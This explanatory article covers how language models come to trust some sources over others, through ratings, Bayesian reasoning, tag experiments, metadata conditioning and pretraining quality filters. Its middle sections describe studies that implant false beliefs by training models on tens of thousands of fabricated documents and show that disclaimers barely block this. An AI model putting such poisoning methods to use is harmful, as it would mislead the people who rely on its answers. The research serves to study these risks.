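# How language models come to trust some sources over others

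## What it means for a language model to trust a source

Large language models are computer programs that generate text using statistical patterns learned from very large collections of writing. Many people now ask them factual questions, and the answers depend in part on which sources a model treats as reliable. *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (Yang and Menczer, 2025) reports that OpenAI's model GPT-4o gave reuters.com a credibility rating of 1.0 on a scale from 0 to 1. The prompt included only the web address, with no article or description of Reuters, the international news agency, so the basis for the rating was already in the model.

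"Trust" here can mean just an estimate of how reliable a source is, and need not involve a feeling or a commitment. The word is often used this way in formal epistemology, the branch of philosophy that describes belief with mathematics, including by Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020) in *Formal models of source reliability*. This definition suits language models because it leaves open what else, if anything, goes on inside them.

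### Training and retrieval

Developers begin by collecting text, much of it from the internet. They remove duplicates and harmful material and try to improve the balance of topics and sources, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes. Pretraining comes next and is by far the largest stage. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) to make the token that followed a little more probable. This happens over billions or trillions of examples, and nobody marks the sentences as true or false. The model learns facts because they help it predict text, and it can learn facts about sources for the same reason. The text after "Reuters reported that" tends to differ from the text after "someone on a forum swore that", and a model that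 captures the difference predicts better.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training, which uses example answers, pairs of answers in which someone has marked one as better, and rewards for responses that people like or that software can verify.

Many assistants also use retrieval, in which software searches for documents and adds them to the model's prompt. These documents may contradict each other or what the model learned in training. Researchers call both situations knowledge conflicts, and the name of a source can determine how the model resolves one. For example, if a ministry's page gives a dam's height as 92 metres and an otherwise identical page from an anonymous account gives 108, the model may choose between the figures based on who published them.

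### Ratings, behaviour and absorbed claims

A source prior is how reliable a model takes a source to be before it weighs the particular claim. The term is not yet settled. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), a study of spiritual and scientific testimony, uses "source priors", while *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), on models that handle images as well as text, has "credibility priors" in its title. Researchers have to infer the prior from what they can observe, and they can easily confuse a model's stated rating, its behavioural preference and what it internalised in training.

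The stated rating is the reliability a model gives for a source when asked directly. It takes little effort to collect and is easy to compare with expert ratings, the scores that human raters at organisations such as NewsGuard or Media Bias/Fact Check assign to outlets under published criteria. But the stated rating is generated text, and a model can generate it even if it has no information about the outlet. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) reports that a Llama model, made by Meta, rated witneygazette.com as medium, with the explanation that it "appears to be a local news website" with a narrow scope. The model could have produced that explanation from the words in the address alone.

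Behavioural preference is the weight a model gives a source in practice, and to measure it a researcher changes the source's name and nothing else. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, show a model two tables about an invented person, building or event. The tables disagree on one detail, and the model must choose between the two values, labelled A and B. The researchers record the probability of A when the tables carry no attribution (context C) and again when each table carries the name of a source (context C′). The source preference is the difference:

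SP = P(A | C′) − P(A | C)

Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 55% without source names, and 70% when a newspaper's name appears above the first table and a social media handle above the second. Its preference for the newspaper over the handle is then +0.15. Schuster and colleagues run every pair in both orders because a model may favour an option just for its position. They use invented subjects so that the model's memory of real people and places doesn't affect the result.

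Both of these measurements take place after training. A model internalises a statement when it absorbs it during training and later treats it as true when answering related questions. This is roughly the definition in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023). For example, if the training text says that a bridge opened in 1931, and the trained model dates the bridge's centenary to 2031, the model has internalised the claim. A user who asks about the centenary sees no source. A model with a source prior would internalise statements from one outlet more readily than equally frequent statements from another.

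The rating, the behaviour and the uptake do not necessarily match. A model may rate a tabloid poorly when asked and still adopt a figure from that tabloid when a search returns it. A developer who corrects the rating may leave the behaviour unchanged.

### How much a report should count

Bayes' rule supplies a standard. Take a claim with a 50% chance of being true before anyone reports on it. Source A asserts it with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.1 if it is false. For source B the figures are 0.6 and 0.4. After a report, the probability of the claim is

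P(true | report) = P(true) × P(report | true) ÷ [P(true) × P(report | true) + P(false) × P(report | false)]

For A this comes to 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.05), or 90%. For B it comes to 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.20), or 60%.

If the claim instead starts at a probability of 1%, A's report raises it to about 8% and B's to about 1.5%. A's figure is low because most such claims are false. Out of 10,000 of them, 100 are true and A asserts 90 of those, while 9,900 are false and A asserts 990 of those. So only 90 of A's 1,080 assertions are correct. A reader can therefore trust a good outlet and still doubt its report of something bizarre, which is why careful experiments keep the claim the same while varying the source's name.

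The calculation is simpler with odds. A report multiplies the odds on a claim by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of the report if the claim is true divided by its chance if the claim is false. This ratio is 9 for A and 1.5 for B, whatever the odds were before the report. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each report adds a fixed amount to the log odds. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) uses this form for a game in which a model must judge which of two urns a chip came from, based partly on what a reporter says. A reporter who is truthful with probability q can add at most log(q ÷ (1 − q)), however strong the evidence behind the report.

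Two independent reports from sources like B each multiply the odds by 1.5, which raises a claim that started at 50% to about 69%. It would take six such reports to outweigh one from A. But if the second outlet reprints whatever the first one publishes, then once the first has made the claim, the copy appears whether the claim is true or false, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 60%.

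The philosopher Goldman set out the proof in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), using the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. His result also covers partial copying. An outlet that reprints 80% of another's stories without checking them adds no evidence, because it is as likely to reprint a false story as a true one (0.8 ÷ 0.8 = 1). If it checks the stories and reprints 80% of the true ones but only 60% of the false ones, the two reports together raise the probability of a claim that started at 50% to about 67%.

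Coady, in *When experts disagree*, rejects the general principle that non-independent opinions add no weight, and argues that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. The sums above hold for a reader who already knows how reliable the first outlet is, but a reader who doesn't might reasonably learn something from a careful editor's choice to reprint that outlet rather than a rival.

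Readers seldom know such figures, so they have to update their belief in the claim and their trust in the source together. Merdes and colleagues compare several formal treatments of this. In the simplest, due to Bovens and Hartmann, a source is either perfectly reliable or a randomiser, which by default amounts to a coin toss. The source prior is a single number, the reader's starting probability that the source is reliable. A prior of 80% reproduces source A exactly (0.8 plus half of 0.2 is 0.9), and 20% reproduces source B. If A reports the even claim, trust in A stays at 80%. If A reports the 1% claim, the probability of the claim rises to about 8% and trust in A drops to about 7%. A's word on some unrelated even claim would then raise that claim's probability only to about 54%. Trust drops so steeply because the scheme assumes that a reliable source never makes a mistake, and it would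 drop less under a scheme that allowed for mistakes. Developers do not build this rule into language models, but it provides a standard against which to compare the models' behaviour.

### Where a source prior could come from

The most obvious explanation for how a model rates news outlets is that it condenses descriptions of them from encyclopedias, rival newspapers and comment threads. Yang and Menczer suggest this as a hypothesis, because the explanations models give for high ratings often call the outlet well established and reputable. But a model's explanation is weak evidence of what produced its rating. If the hypothesis is right, the ratings reflect an outlet's reputation, whether or not the outlet deserves it.

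A model could come to trust a source because its statements agree with other text, even if no text describes the source as reliable. When an outlet's statements keep matching the rest of the training text, learning them helps the model predict other documents. *Taken out of context* (2023) uses this idea in an experiment, defining a source's reliability as the share of other training examples that match it. However, a source can match other text without being accurate. Newspapers reprint agency dispatches, so some of the apparent agreement between Reuters and other text is between a dispatch and its copies. Goldman's point about followers therefore applies to a training collection as much as to a panel of experts.

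A language model might treat a source as trustworthy because its name is familiar. But a source's popularity, meaning how widely people read or mention it, is different from its reliability, which is how often it is right. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) uses test outlets whose popularity and reliability vary separately, so it can check whether models confuse the two.

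The selection of training data also matters because it determines how much text from each outlet a model is trained on. A filter can change these proportions even if it doesn't select by outlet. For example, a filter that favours long, edited prose will keep more of a broadsheet than of a message board.

In post-training, the last stage of training, people who compare draft answers may prefer one that cites a ministry to one that cites a blog, and the rewards pass that preference on to the model. Post-training is unlikely to be the only origin of the model's preference. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a set of small open models, the base models already rank speakers by credibility and post-training rescales that ranking.

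Reuters is a poor case for telling these origins apart because it is famous, well spoken of and widely reprinted. Outlets for which the origins predict different levels of trust are more informative. One example is a comparison between a statistical office that few people mention but that is nearly always right and a tabloid with millions of readers and a bad record. The model should trust the office more if agreement drives its prior, and the tabloid more if frequency does.

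### Comparing two orderings

Much of the evidence on these questions consists of rank correlations, numbers from −1 to 1 that measure how closely two orderings agree. Here are an expert's scores and a model's scores for five invented outlets.

| Outlet | Expert score (0–100) | Expert rank | Model score (0–1) | Model rank | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courier | 95 | 1 | 0.90 | 2 | 1 |
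| Herald | 80 | 2 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |
| Gazette | 70 | 3 | 0.80 | 3 | 0 |
| Star | 40 | 4 | 0.60 | 5 | 1 |
| Buzz | 20 | 5 | 0.70 | 4 | 1 |

Spearman's version, written ρ, adds up the squared differences in rank. With n outlets and no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

which gives 1 − 24 ÷ 120, or 0.8. Kendall's version counts pairs. Five outlets make ten pairs, of which the expert and the model put eight in the same order and two in opposite orders, so the result is (8 − 2) ÷ 10, or 0.6. The two coefficients differ on identical data, and a reader should not set a Spearman figure from one study against a Kendall figure from another. Large errors cost a great deal. Had the model kept the expert's order but swapped the Courier with the Buzz, ρ would have been −0.6.

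Yang and Menczer use Spearman's coefficient because credibility ratings do not follow a normal distribution, and because a measure such as percentage correct would need an arbitrary cutoff between good and bad outlets. However, rank correlation ignores the level of the scores. In the table, the model gives the Buzz 0.70 and the expert gives it 20 out of 100, but this difference in level does not affect ρ. A model that put all five outlets between 0.90 and 0.94, in the expert's order, would have a perfect ρ of 1.

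Correlation can also measure trust in a model's behaviour. Ashkinaze and colleagues ask a model a question with a numerical answer, tell it that a named outlet gives a different number, and ask again. If the answer moves from 40 to 50, the update is 10. They measure source discernment, changing one's answer more for a reliable source than for an unreliable one, as the Spearman correlation between the size of the updates and the reliability of the outlets. They also compare pairs of outlets on the same question, with the same degree of distortion, and count how often the more reliable outlet produces the larger update. A model that scores low on either measure may have misjudged which outlets are reliable, or it may have a correct estimate and fail to use it. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* credits this distinction to Ashkinaze and colleagues.

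## Experiments on how training teaches a model which sources to believe

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov and colleagues avoided the complications of real outlets such as Reuters by inventing sources with no reputation, readership or house style. Each source is a string of six random characters, and the strings differ only in whether the statements attached to them agree with the rest of the training text.

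### Random tags in place of sources

The experiment starts from Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion weights that has already learned much about famous people in pretraining. The researchers picked 4,000 of these people and wrote six questions about each, covering gender, dates of birth and death, region, occupation and nationality. They replaced the names in most of the questions with random aliases. If Cleopatra's alias is "xyz", the training text contains the question "What did xyz do?" and the answer "Queen", but not her name.

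A separate document, called a definition, links the alias to the name. It consists of a tag, the alias and the name, as in "hqzmvt xyz Cleopatra". The tag represents the source. It is random, so the model cannot have learned a meaning for it in pretraining.

In the first stage of training, the definitions for 1,000 people carry a tag that appears only on correct definitions, so everything the model reads about xyz is true of Cleopatra. The definitions for another 1,000 people carry a tag that appears only on wrong ones. For example, one of these might link the alias "abc" to Socrates when, according to the answers about abc, that person lived in the United Kingdom. Definitions and questions are always in separate documents.

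Five of the six questions about each person go into the training text, and the researchers keep the sixth for testing. Suppose the sixth question about xyz is where she lived. A model that has connected xyz with Cleopatra can answer "Africa" from its pretraining, while one that hasn't must guess from the other five answers. The researchers replaced exact dates with centuries and decades, because a precise birthday could identify the person without any definition.

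After this stage, the model did better on the held-out questions when an alias had a reliable definition than when it had none. It did slightly worse with an unreliable definition than with none, so it had learned some of the false links even though they didn't help it answer its training questions.

The model could have produced that result by learning about each alias separately, so a second stage tests whether it has learned a source prior. The model now trains on definitions of new aliases for new people, with no questions. The reliable tag appears on 320 of these definitions and the unreliable tag on another 320, and this time all of them are true. A model that ignores the tags should learn both groups equally well, while one that has come to distrust the unreliable tag should do worse on the definitions that carry it.

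The model did worse on the second group. The researchers ran the experiment 20 times, with new aliases, tags and groupings each time, and describe the difference as small but significant. The gap was wider when they asked directly for the name behind an alias, although accuracy on that question was lower overall. The training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training text, was almost identical for the two kinds of definition. So the model had learned to predict both kinds about equally well but made more use of one.

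Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning. Meta-learning is learning that changes how a model learns later, and this case is implicit because nobody designed the training algorithm to produce it. Nothing in the second stage rewarded the model for treating the tags differently.

One result is hard to reconcile with the word "trust". The second stage also included definitions with a third tag that was new to the model. On the direct question about names, the model did better with this new tag than with the reliable one, and the researchers write that they are unsure how to explain it. When they combined both stages into a single round of training, the model did better with the reliable tag. If the first stage only taught the model to discount the unreliable source, that would not explain why the reliable tag, despite its perfect record, did worse than a new one in the two-stage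 training. The secure finding is only that the model learned more from the reliable tag than from the unreliable one.

### Imperfect sources and larger models

In the main experiment, the good tag was always right and the bad tag always wrong. Real sources such as newspapers are not this consistent, so the researchers varied how often the good tag was right and the bad tag wrong. At 50%, the tags carried no information and the model treated them the same. The difference in how it treated them grew as the tags became more informative.

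When the mostly reliable tag was right 95% of the time, the model took up its false definitions more than the true definitions from the mostly unreliable tag, even though the training questions contradicted the former and supported the latter. The model gave more weight to the tag's general record than to direct evidence about the particular alias. Under Bayes' rule, a claim from a source that is right 95% of the time has odds of 19 to 1 in its favour, but one answer that rules out Cleopatra should be enough to reject the claim that xyz is Cleopatra, whatever the tag.

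The effect first becomes noticeable in models with about 1 billion weights and is stronger in larger ones. Part of the reason may be that small models know less. A model that does not know where Socrates lived cannot notice that a definition is wrong. The researchers found the same effect in Llama 2 with 7 billion weights and in a second dataset about films and books. A tiny model trained from scratch on number puzzles also showed it weakly, so the effect does not require ordinary pretraining.

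The effect depends on word order. It is clear when the tag comes first, the alias second and the person's name last, but it mostly disappears when the name comes before the alias. This matches a known weakness of language models, which often fail to learn "B is A" after training on "A is B". A human reader who trusted a source would be unlikely to stop trusting it because of word order.

### Why a tag changes what a model learns

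The researchers offer two compatible explanations, the first of which concerns gradients. For each training example, the algorithm computes a gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust the weights so that the model predicts that example better. If the gradients of two examples point the same way, learning one also improves the prediction of the other. The first stage may change the weights so that the gradient of a definition is closer in direction to the gradients of questions about its alias when the definition has the reliable tag than when it has the unreliable one. Learning a new definition with the reliable tag would then also help the model answer questions about its alias correctly.

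Cosine similarity measures this alignment. For a definition with gradient g and a question with gradient h, it is

cos(g, h) = (g · h) ÷ (|g| × |h|)

which is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The researchers computed it for second-stage definitions before the model had trained on any of them. As the explanation requires, alignment was higher for the reliable tag.

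They also investigated what produces the alignment. Models are normally trained on small random batches of examples, and earlier theoretical work suggested that this favours aligned gradients, more strongly when the batches are smaller. Larger batches weakened the effect, and it practically disappeared when each batch held nearly the whole dataset. But large batches also lowered accuracy overall, so the experiment cannot show that the effect weakened because the gradients were less aligned.

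The second explanation is selective retrieval. The model might store definitions with different tags in slightly different places in its weights and learn to draw on one place more than the other when it answers questions. It would store new definitions near older ones with the same tag and so treat them the same way. To test this, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to detect which tag an alias's definition had carried. With the standard word order, the probe failed even though the effect was present. The model therefore probably doesn't look up the tag when it answers, but it could still retrieve more from one place than the other. If real sources work the same way, a model could favour facts from Reuters without keeping any usable record that they came from Reuters.

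*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), a study of how models infer explanations from facts scattered through their training data, offers a more abstract description, in which a source's reliability is a hypothesis that explains the observed questions and answers. This accounts for the difference between the two tags and the effect of making them less consistent. It explains the result for the new tag less well, because a model reasoning this way should trust a source with a perfect record more than an unknown one.

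### Famous names on false documents

A random tag attached to a thousand examples is very different from a newspaper's name in an ordinary article. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) came closer to the ordinary case in *Believe It or Not*, a study of how deeply a model can absorb a false fact. One of their 24 facts is that bakers bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). For each fact, they had a language model write 40,000 documents, including news stories, textbooks and academic papers, set in a world where the fact is true. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model than Pythia, on these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

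The documents contained invented experts and institutions. In an appendix, Slocum and colleagues tested whether these mattered by having Claude, Anthropic's model, rewrite the collection in several ways, changing as little else as possible. One version replaced the invented names with well-known, credible people and institutions, another used different but believable invented names, and a third removed the affiliations and other marks of credibility. All three versions left the trained model about equally convinced of the false facts.

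A fourth version replaced technical language with plain wording, which lowered belief somewhat on some tests. The drop was clearest on a test in which the model judges whether a true or a false account of the subject is more likely. Both accounts are full of technical language, so a model trained on plain wording may have recognised the false one less readily. The plain versions also changed more of the text and often read more generically. The result is therefore weak evidence that a scholarly tone makes a model more credulous.

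Several differences between the two studies could explain why this result seems to contradict the experiment with tags. The most important is probably whether the source predicted anything. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' tags predicted whether a definition would agree with other documents in the same training run. Slocum and colleagues' training text didn't mix reliable and unreliable sources, so a famous name didn't predict whether a claim would agree with other documents. Any extra trust in Stanford would have had to carry over from pretraining, where the mention of a famous university may be a poor guide to accuracy. Anyone can write that Stanford researchers have found something, and much of what people write in that form is wrong.

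A second difference is that all the synthetic documents in a run agreed with each other, whereas a source prior is most needed when sources disagree. The experiment compares a model trained only on documents with famous names to one trained only on documents without them. It doesn't show which source a model would believe if Stanford and an unknown blog gave different baking temperatures in equal numbers of documents.

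The large number of documents may also have hidden an effect. If 40 independent reports each multiply the odds on a claim by only 1.5, together they multiply the odds by about 11 million, and whether the sources were good or mediocre hardly matters. The 40,000 documents all came from one description of an imaginary world, so a careful reader would have counted them as copies, but there is no sign that the model did. Slocum and colleagues found that belief in a false fact usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, so a credibility test in that range would be more sensitive. Saturation can't fully explain the result, however, because plain wording did lower belief on the comparison test and changing the names did not.

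Model size is an unlikely explanation. Implicit meta-learning was stronger in the larger models that Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested, so a model with 70 billion weights should have shown more of it.

### Agreement can stand in for truth

Slocum and colleagues also tested which features of the documents affected the model's belief. They started with a poor set that was vague, sometimes contradicted the imaginary world and had placeholders instead of names. Making the documents consistent with that world, or having them state the false fact more directly, raised belief substantially, while making them more realistic had much less effect.

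Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, isolated the role of consistency in an experiment with no sources at all. He trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version the errors were random. In another, every wrong solution to a given type of problem followed the same false rule. He then measured how much probability the model gave to the correct solution as a share of everything it might plausibly have written:

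share = P(correct) ÷ [P(correct) + sum of P(each possible error)]

A model that only reproduces how often it saw each solution scores 50%. When the errors were random, the largest of the four models in the main experiment (86 million weights) scored 59.0%, a mild preference for the correct solution. The three smaller models showed no such preference. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, no model preferred the correct solution, and the largest scored 48.8%.

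Researchers more often compare the correct solution with a single wrong one, which can make a model seem to prefer the truth when it doesn't. A wrong solution can take a dozen forms, and a model that spreads its probability over all of them will give little to any one. By this measure, the same 86-million-weight model chose correctly 87.4% of the time when the errors were random, which would have suggested a much stronger preference for the truth.

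A consistent falsehood does not always match the truth. When one false rule corrupted only the first multiplication in a calculation and left the remaining steps correct, the correct solution still got 55.6%, and Krestnikov cannot fully explain why. These are also tiny models working on mathematics. Still, the broader result suggests that scattered mistakes by careless outlets partly cancel out, whereas outlets that repeat one coherent false story give a model no way to distinguish it from a true one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues raise the same worry about source priors, that a conspiracy theory with enough consistent support in the training text could make its own sources look reliable.

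### Documents that carry a warning

Slocum and colleagues put a warning at the top of every synthetic document, saying that it was written to make language models believe something false. In a longer version, they also listed which parts were untrue. Both warnings reduced belief in the most outlandish claims, such as a new law of gravity, but had little or no effect on belief in more plausible ones. Even labelling the documents as fakes from "Makebelievistan" made no difference to belief in the plausible claims.

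When the researchers showed the models the documents and asked whether they were trustworthy, the models easily picked out the disclaimer and identified the contents as false. A model can therefore judge a document correctly when it reads it in a prompt and still absorb its claims in training, an extreme case of the gap between a stated rating and internalisation. The tag experiment suggests a possible reason. In that experiment, the training text contained evidence of how reliable the tags were. There is no such evidence for a disclaimer that appears on every document about a false fact when nothing else in the run contradicts that fact.

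Slocum and colleagues found one method that consistently prevented the model from adopting the false belief. They trained it on conversations whose opening instructions stated that a set of facts was false and that the model had to pretend they were true. Once the researchers removed the instruction, the model no longer expressed the false belief. They suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role without changing its ordinary answers. Placing the same instruction at the top of a document was less effective.

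How far a learned claim appears to spread depends on how it is tested. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false documents and compared them with models trained on matching true ones. When asked directly, the misled models gave the false answer between 95.8% and 100% of the time. In a game where the same fact should have determined which card to choose, false choices rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. Slocum and colleagues, however, found that their models used implanted facts in practical tasks, such as writing software for an oven. They also found that training on more varied documents helped models apply a fact to indirect questions but changed their direct answers little. Differences in the training documents may therefore explain some of the disagreement, although the tasks also differed.

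Tian and Rizoiu also used misleading Facebook posts that inflated the number of people arrested for arson during the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. After training, some models left out the inflated number but still stated that people had been arrested for arson, which a test that checks only the number would miss. In experiments on sources, direct questions can show almost no difference between a good source and a bad one when nearly every false statement passes them.

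### Web addresses in pretraining

Ordinary pretraining text has no tags like those Krasheninnikov and colleagues used. Developers usually strip out information about where a document came from, and *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy in language models, argues that models must therefore tell sources apart mainly by superficial features of style. Some documents name their publisher in the text, but many do not. An obvious remedy is to put each document's web address back into the training text.

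In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each page's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text. The model had to predict only the text, not the domain name. They left the domain names out for the last 10% of training so that the finished model would work without them. A model with 1.6 billion weights trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten tests of knowledge and reasoning. A standard model needed 240 billion tokens to match it, so adding domain names reduced the data needed by a third.

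This is consistent with the model having learned which sites to believe and stopped learning from the rest. Gao and colleagues checked what the addresses contributed by replacing them with other labels.

| Text placed before each document | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 55.7 |
| Domain name | 56.7 |
| Full address of the page | 56.8 |
| Ending only, such as "org" | 56.2 |
| Domain name scrambled into a random string | 56.7 |
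| Short topic label written by another model | 56.6 |

The scrambled addresses did exactly as well as the real ones, so the benefit does not come from what the model can read in an address, such as that it belongs to an encyclopedia. The model could still be learning about sources, because a scrambled address marks every page from one site with the same string. The tag experiment shows that a model can learn how reliable a random string is from its track record.

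Topic labels produced nearly the same gain, which is more informative because a label such as "technology leader biography" groups pages by subject, across good and bad sites. Gao and colleagues conclude that the labels help by grouping documents together, and they offer two possible reasons. The model may learn to prioritise useful groups, which would be something like a source prior. Or it may just learn a better-organised representation of the text that contains no information about the quality of each group. They tested neither explanation and ran each experiment only once, although they argue that chance variation is small.

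Two later papers from researchers at EPFL, a Swiss university, complicate the earlier findings. For *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained models with 1.5 billion weights on a collection of educational web pages. With full addresses attached to the pages, a model needed only 60 billion tokens to match a standard model trained on 100 billion. But the advantage appeared only when the test prompt included five worked examples. With the examples, the model trained with addresses averaged 47.8% and the standard one 46.7%; without them, the scores were 46.9% and 46.7%. The team also could not reproduce Gao and colleagues' result using those researchers' exact method, and mentions differences in the data, models and testing software as possible reasons.

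They also tried labelling each page with a score for its educational quality, but this did not help. That was evidence against the idea that addresses work by signalling which pages are good, since a direct quality label should then work at least as well. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) weakens that argument. The earlier scores had only three levels, and scores on a scale at least ten times finer saved about as much data as addresses did. Finer topic labels also helped. Giving the model both the address and the fine quality score sped up early training, but by the end this had no advantage over using just one of them.

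The detail in a label therefore seems to matter more than whether it describes quality, subject or source. Some of the gain also appeared with labels that contained no information about the document. When Fan, Hashemi and colleagues put five new, meaningless tokens in front of every page for the model to learn to use, the average rose from 46.7% to 47.1%, compared with 47.7% for addresses. The model's attention to these tokens reflected the quality of the page, so it had learned something about quality from the text alone. Full addresses have another advantage because the part after the domain often summarises the page and so reveals some of the words that follow.

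The training data also limits what these two papers can show about trust. The collection keeps only pages that a classifier rated 3 or higher for educational value on a scale from 0 to 5. Because this filter removes the worst pages, learning which sites to discount helps a model less. The rating also doesn't measure accuracy, so a well-organised lesson can score highly even if it is wrong.

Gao and colleagues' model learned that sites differ. On a set of common-sense questions, it scored 54.7% with no address in front of them, 53.6% with the address of 4chan, an anonymous message board, and 60.9% with the address of FactMonster, a trivia site. But an invented address, factquizmaster.com, also improved its answers on tests of common knowledge. The address affects what kind of text the model produces, and a model that is good at predicting an unreliable site will reproduce that site's mistakes.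 This requires knowledge about sources, but a model could have that knowledge and still believe all sources equally when no address is present.

Of their ten tests, TruthfulQA comes closest to that question, because it checks whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. Adding addresses raised the score from 35.2% to 38.5%. Training the standard model on 80 billion more tokens raised it to 37.8%, so most of the improvement could come from faster learning in general.

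*The SMeL Test* describes models trained with addresses as small proofs of concept and predicts that more capable ones will get better at telling sources apart. A direct test would reuse the second stage of the tag experiment. It would pair one figure for a dam's height with a site that has a good record in the training text, and a different figure, equally often, with a site that has a bad record, then ask for the height with no address in the prompt.

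## What the training text contains: quality filters, state media and planted stories

A site's record of agreeing with other documents depends on which documents are in the training text, and developers decide much of that before training starts. They usually begin with a crawl, a bulk copy of public web pages, and discard most of it. Experiments with random tags suggest that a model learns more from sources whose statements match other documents. If so, this selection helps determine which sources the model comes to favour.

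### How a quality filter works

Many developers select pages with a quality classifier, a small program that scores each page. They train it to distinguish documents they consider good, such as Wikipedia articles, from a random sample of web pages. They then run it over the whole crawl and keep the pages that score high.

A simple classifier has a weight for each word or short phrase. It adds up the weights for a page and turns the total, z, into a probability:

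P(high quality) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose "according to" has a weight of 0.8, "lol" has a weight of −1.5 and nothing else counts. A page that contains "according to" but not "lol" scores 69%, and a page that contains both scores 33%. A page's truth affects its score only if true and false pages tend to use different words.

OpenAI used a filter of this kind for its 2020 model, GPT-3. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt it from OpenAI's description. As examples of good writing, they used Wikipedia, a large collection of books and OpenWebText, a set of pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three upvotes. The BBC and the Guardian supplied the most pages to OpenWebText, at 1.5% each, and the Daily Mail was also in the top ten.

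The researchers ran the filter on articles from American high school newspapers. Papers from larger schools in richer, more urban and better educated areas scored higher, but each effect was small. Where local home values were twice as high, for example, the average score was about one percentage point higher, and all the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools. Subject matter had a much larger effect. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food.

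They also tested whether the scores tracked factual reliability by scoring about 9,900 articles from outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check rates high for factual reporting and 7,700 from outlets it rates low. They found no significant difference between the two sets of scores (p = 0.085). With samples this large, that p-value corresponds to a gap of at most about 2 percentage points between the shares of the two groups that would pass any given cutoff, so the filter would have admitted articles from the unreliable outlets almost as often as those from the reliable ones.

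### What open pipelines do now

Developers of open models publish how they select their data, but makers of leading commercial models mostly do not. Many open pipelines now score pages for educational value. The developers of FineWeb-Edu, a widely used collection, had a Llama model grade sample pages from 0 to 5 and trained a small classifier to imitate its grades. Keeping only pages that score at least 3 cuts the original 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion, according to *GneissWeb* (2025), while a cutoff of 2 leaves 5.4 trillion.

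One language model's grades for web pages therefore help to choose the training text for later models. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open multilingual model, describes training data from two large collections that had both gone through this classifier, so any bias in the original grades would affect both.

Different filters favour different kinds of writing. *SmolLM2* (2025) compares FineWeb-Edu with DCLM, a collection that uses a different classifier and has more conversational text. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu did better on tests of school and university subjects, while models trained on DCLM did better on some tests of common sense. The developers chose a mixture of 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM based on test scores, but the proportions also affect how much text from textbooks and forums a model is trained on.

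Some recent pipelines rank pages instead of applying a single cutoff. *Olmo 3* (2025) sorts pages into 24 topics and divides each topic into 20 tiers by quality score. A page about food is then ranked only against other pages about food, which should reduce the kind of bias towards politics that Gururangan and colleagues found. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) builds on this method and uses the tiers to decide how many times to repeat a page in training. Such a filter affects how often a model sees an outlet's claims, as well as whether it sees them at all.

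The Beam team judged classifiers mainly by training models on the data each one selected and measuring how well those models predicted other text. Their own classifier made training on general web text 1.35 times as efficient as DCLM's. This test is a sensible way to choose data for a capable model, but a classifier could do well on it while letting through well-written falsehoods, because they also help a model predict well-written text.

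Style alone can get a page past a quality filter. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) asked a language model to rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. They scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two similar ones. The average score from FineWeb-Edu's classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the averages from the other two rose by more. Depending on the classifier, between 5% and just over 7% of the pages scored 2 or less in their original form but passed a cutoff of 3 once rewritten. The rewriting model may have altered some of the content by mistake, so these figures are approximate.

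The original grades are part of the problem. People graded 100 pages using the same instructions as the Llama model, and their scores averaged 0.77 points lower. The gap may be smaller on ordinary pages, because the researchers picked pages whose scores had changed most after rewriting.

Filters like these probably give outlets with formal prose a larger share of the training text, but none of these studies measured whether this changes how much a model trusts a particular outlet. Measuring it would require training two models on differently filtered text and comparing which outlets they favour.

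Developers can also deliberately filter text by source. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes extra filtering of Russian-language text to remove state propaganda. The developers argue that Russian law suppresses alternative views on subjects such as the war in Ukraine, so agreement with the government looks more common on the Russian-language web than it is. Their reasoning fits the experiments on consistency in training data, in which models did not favor the truth over a falsehood that followed a consistent rule.

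### State media in the training text

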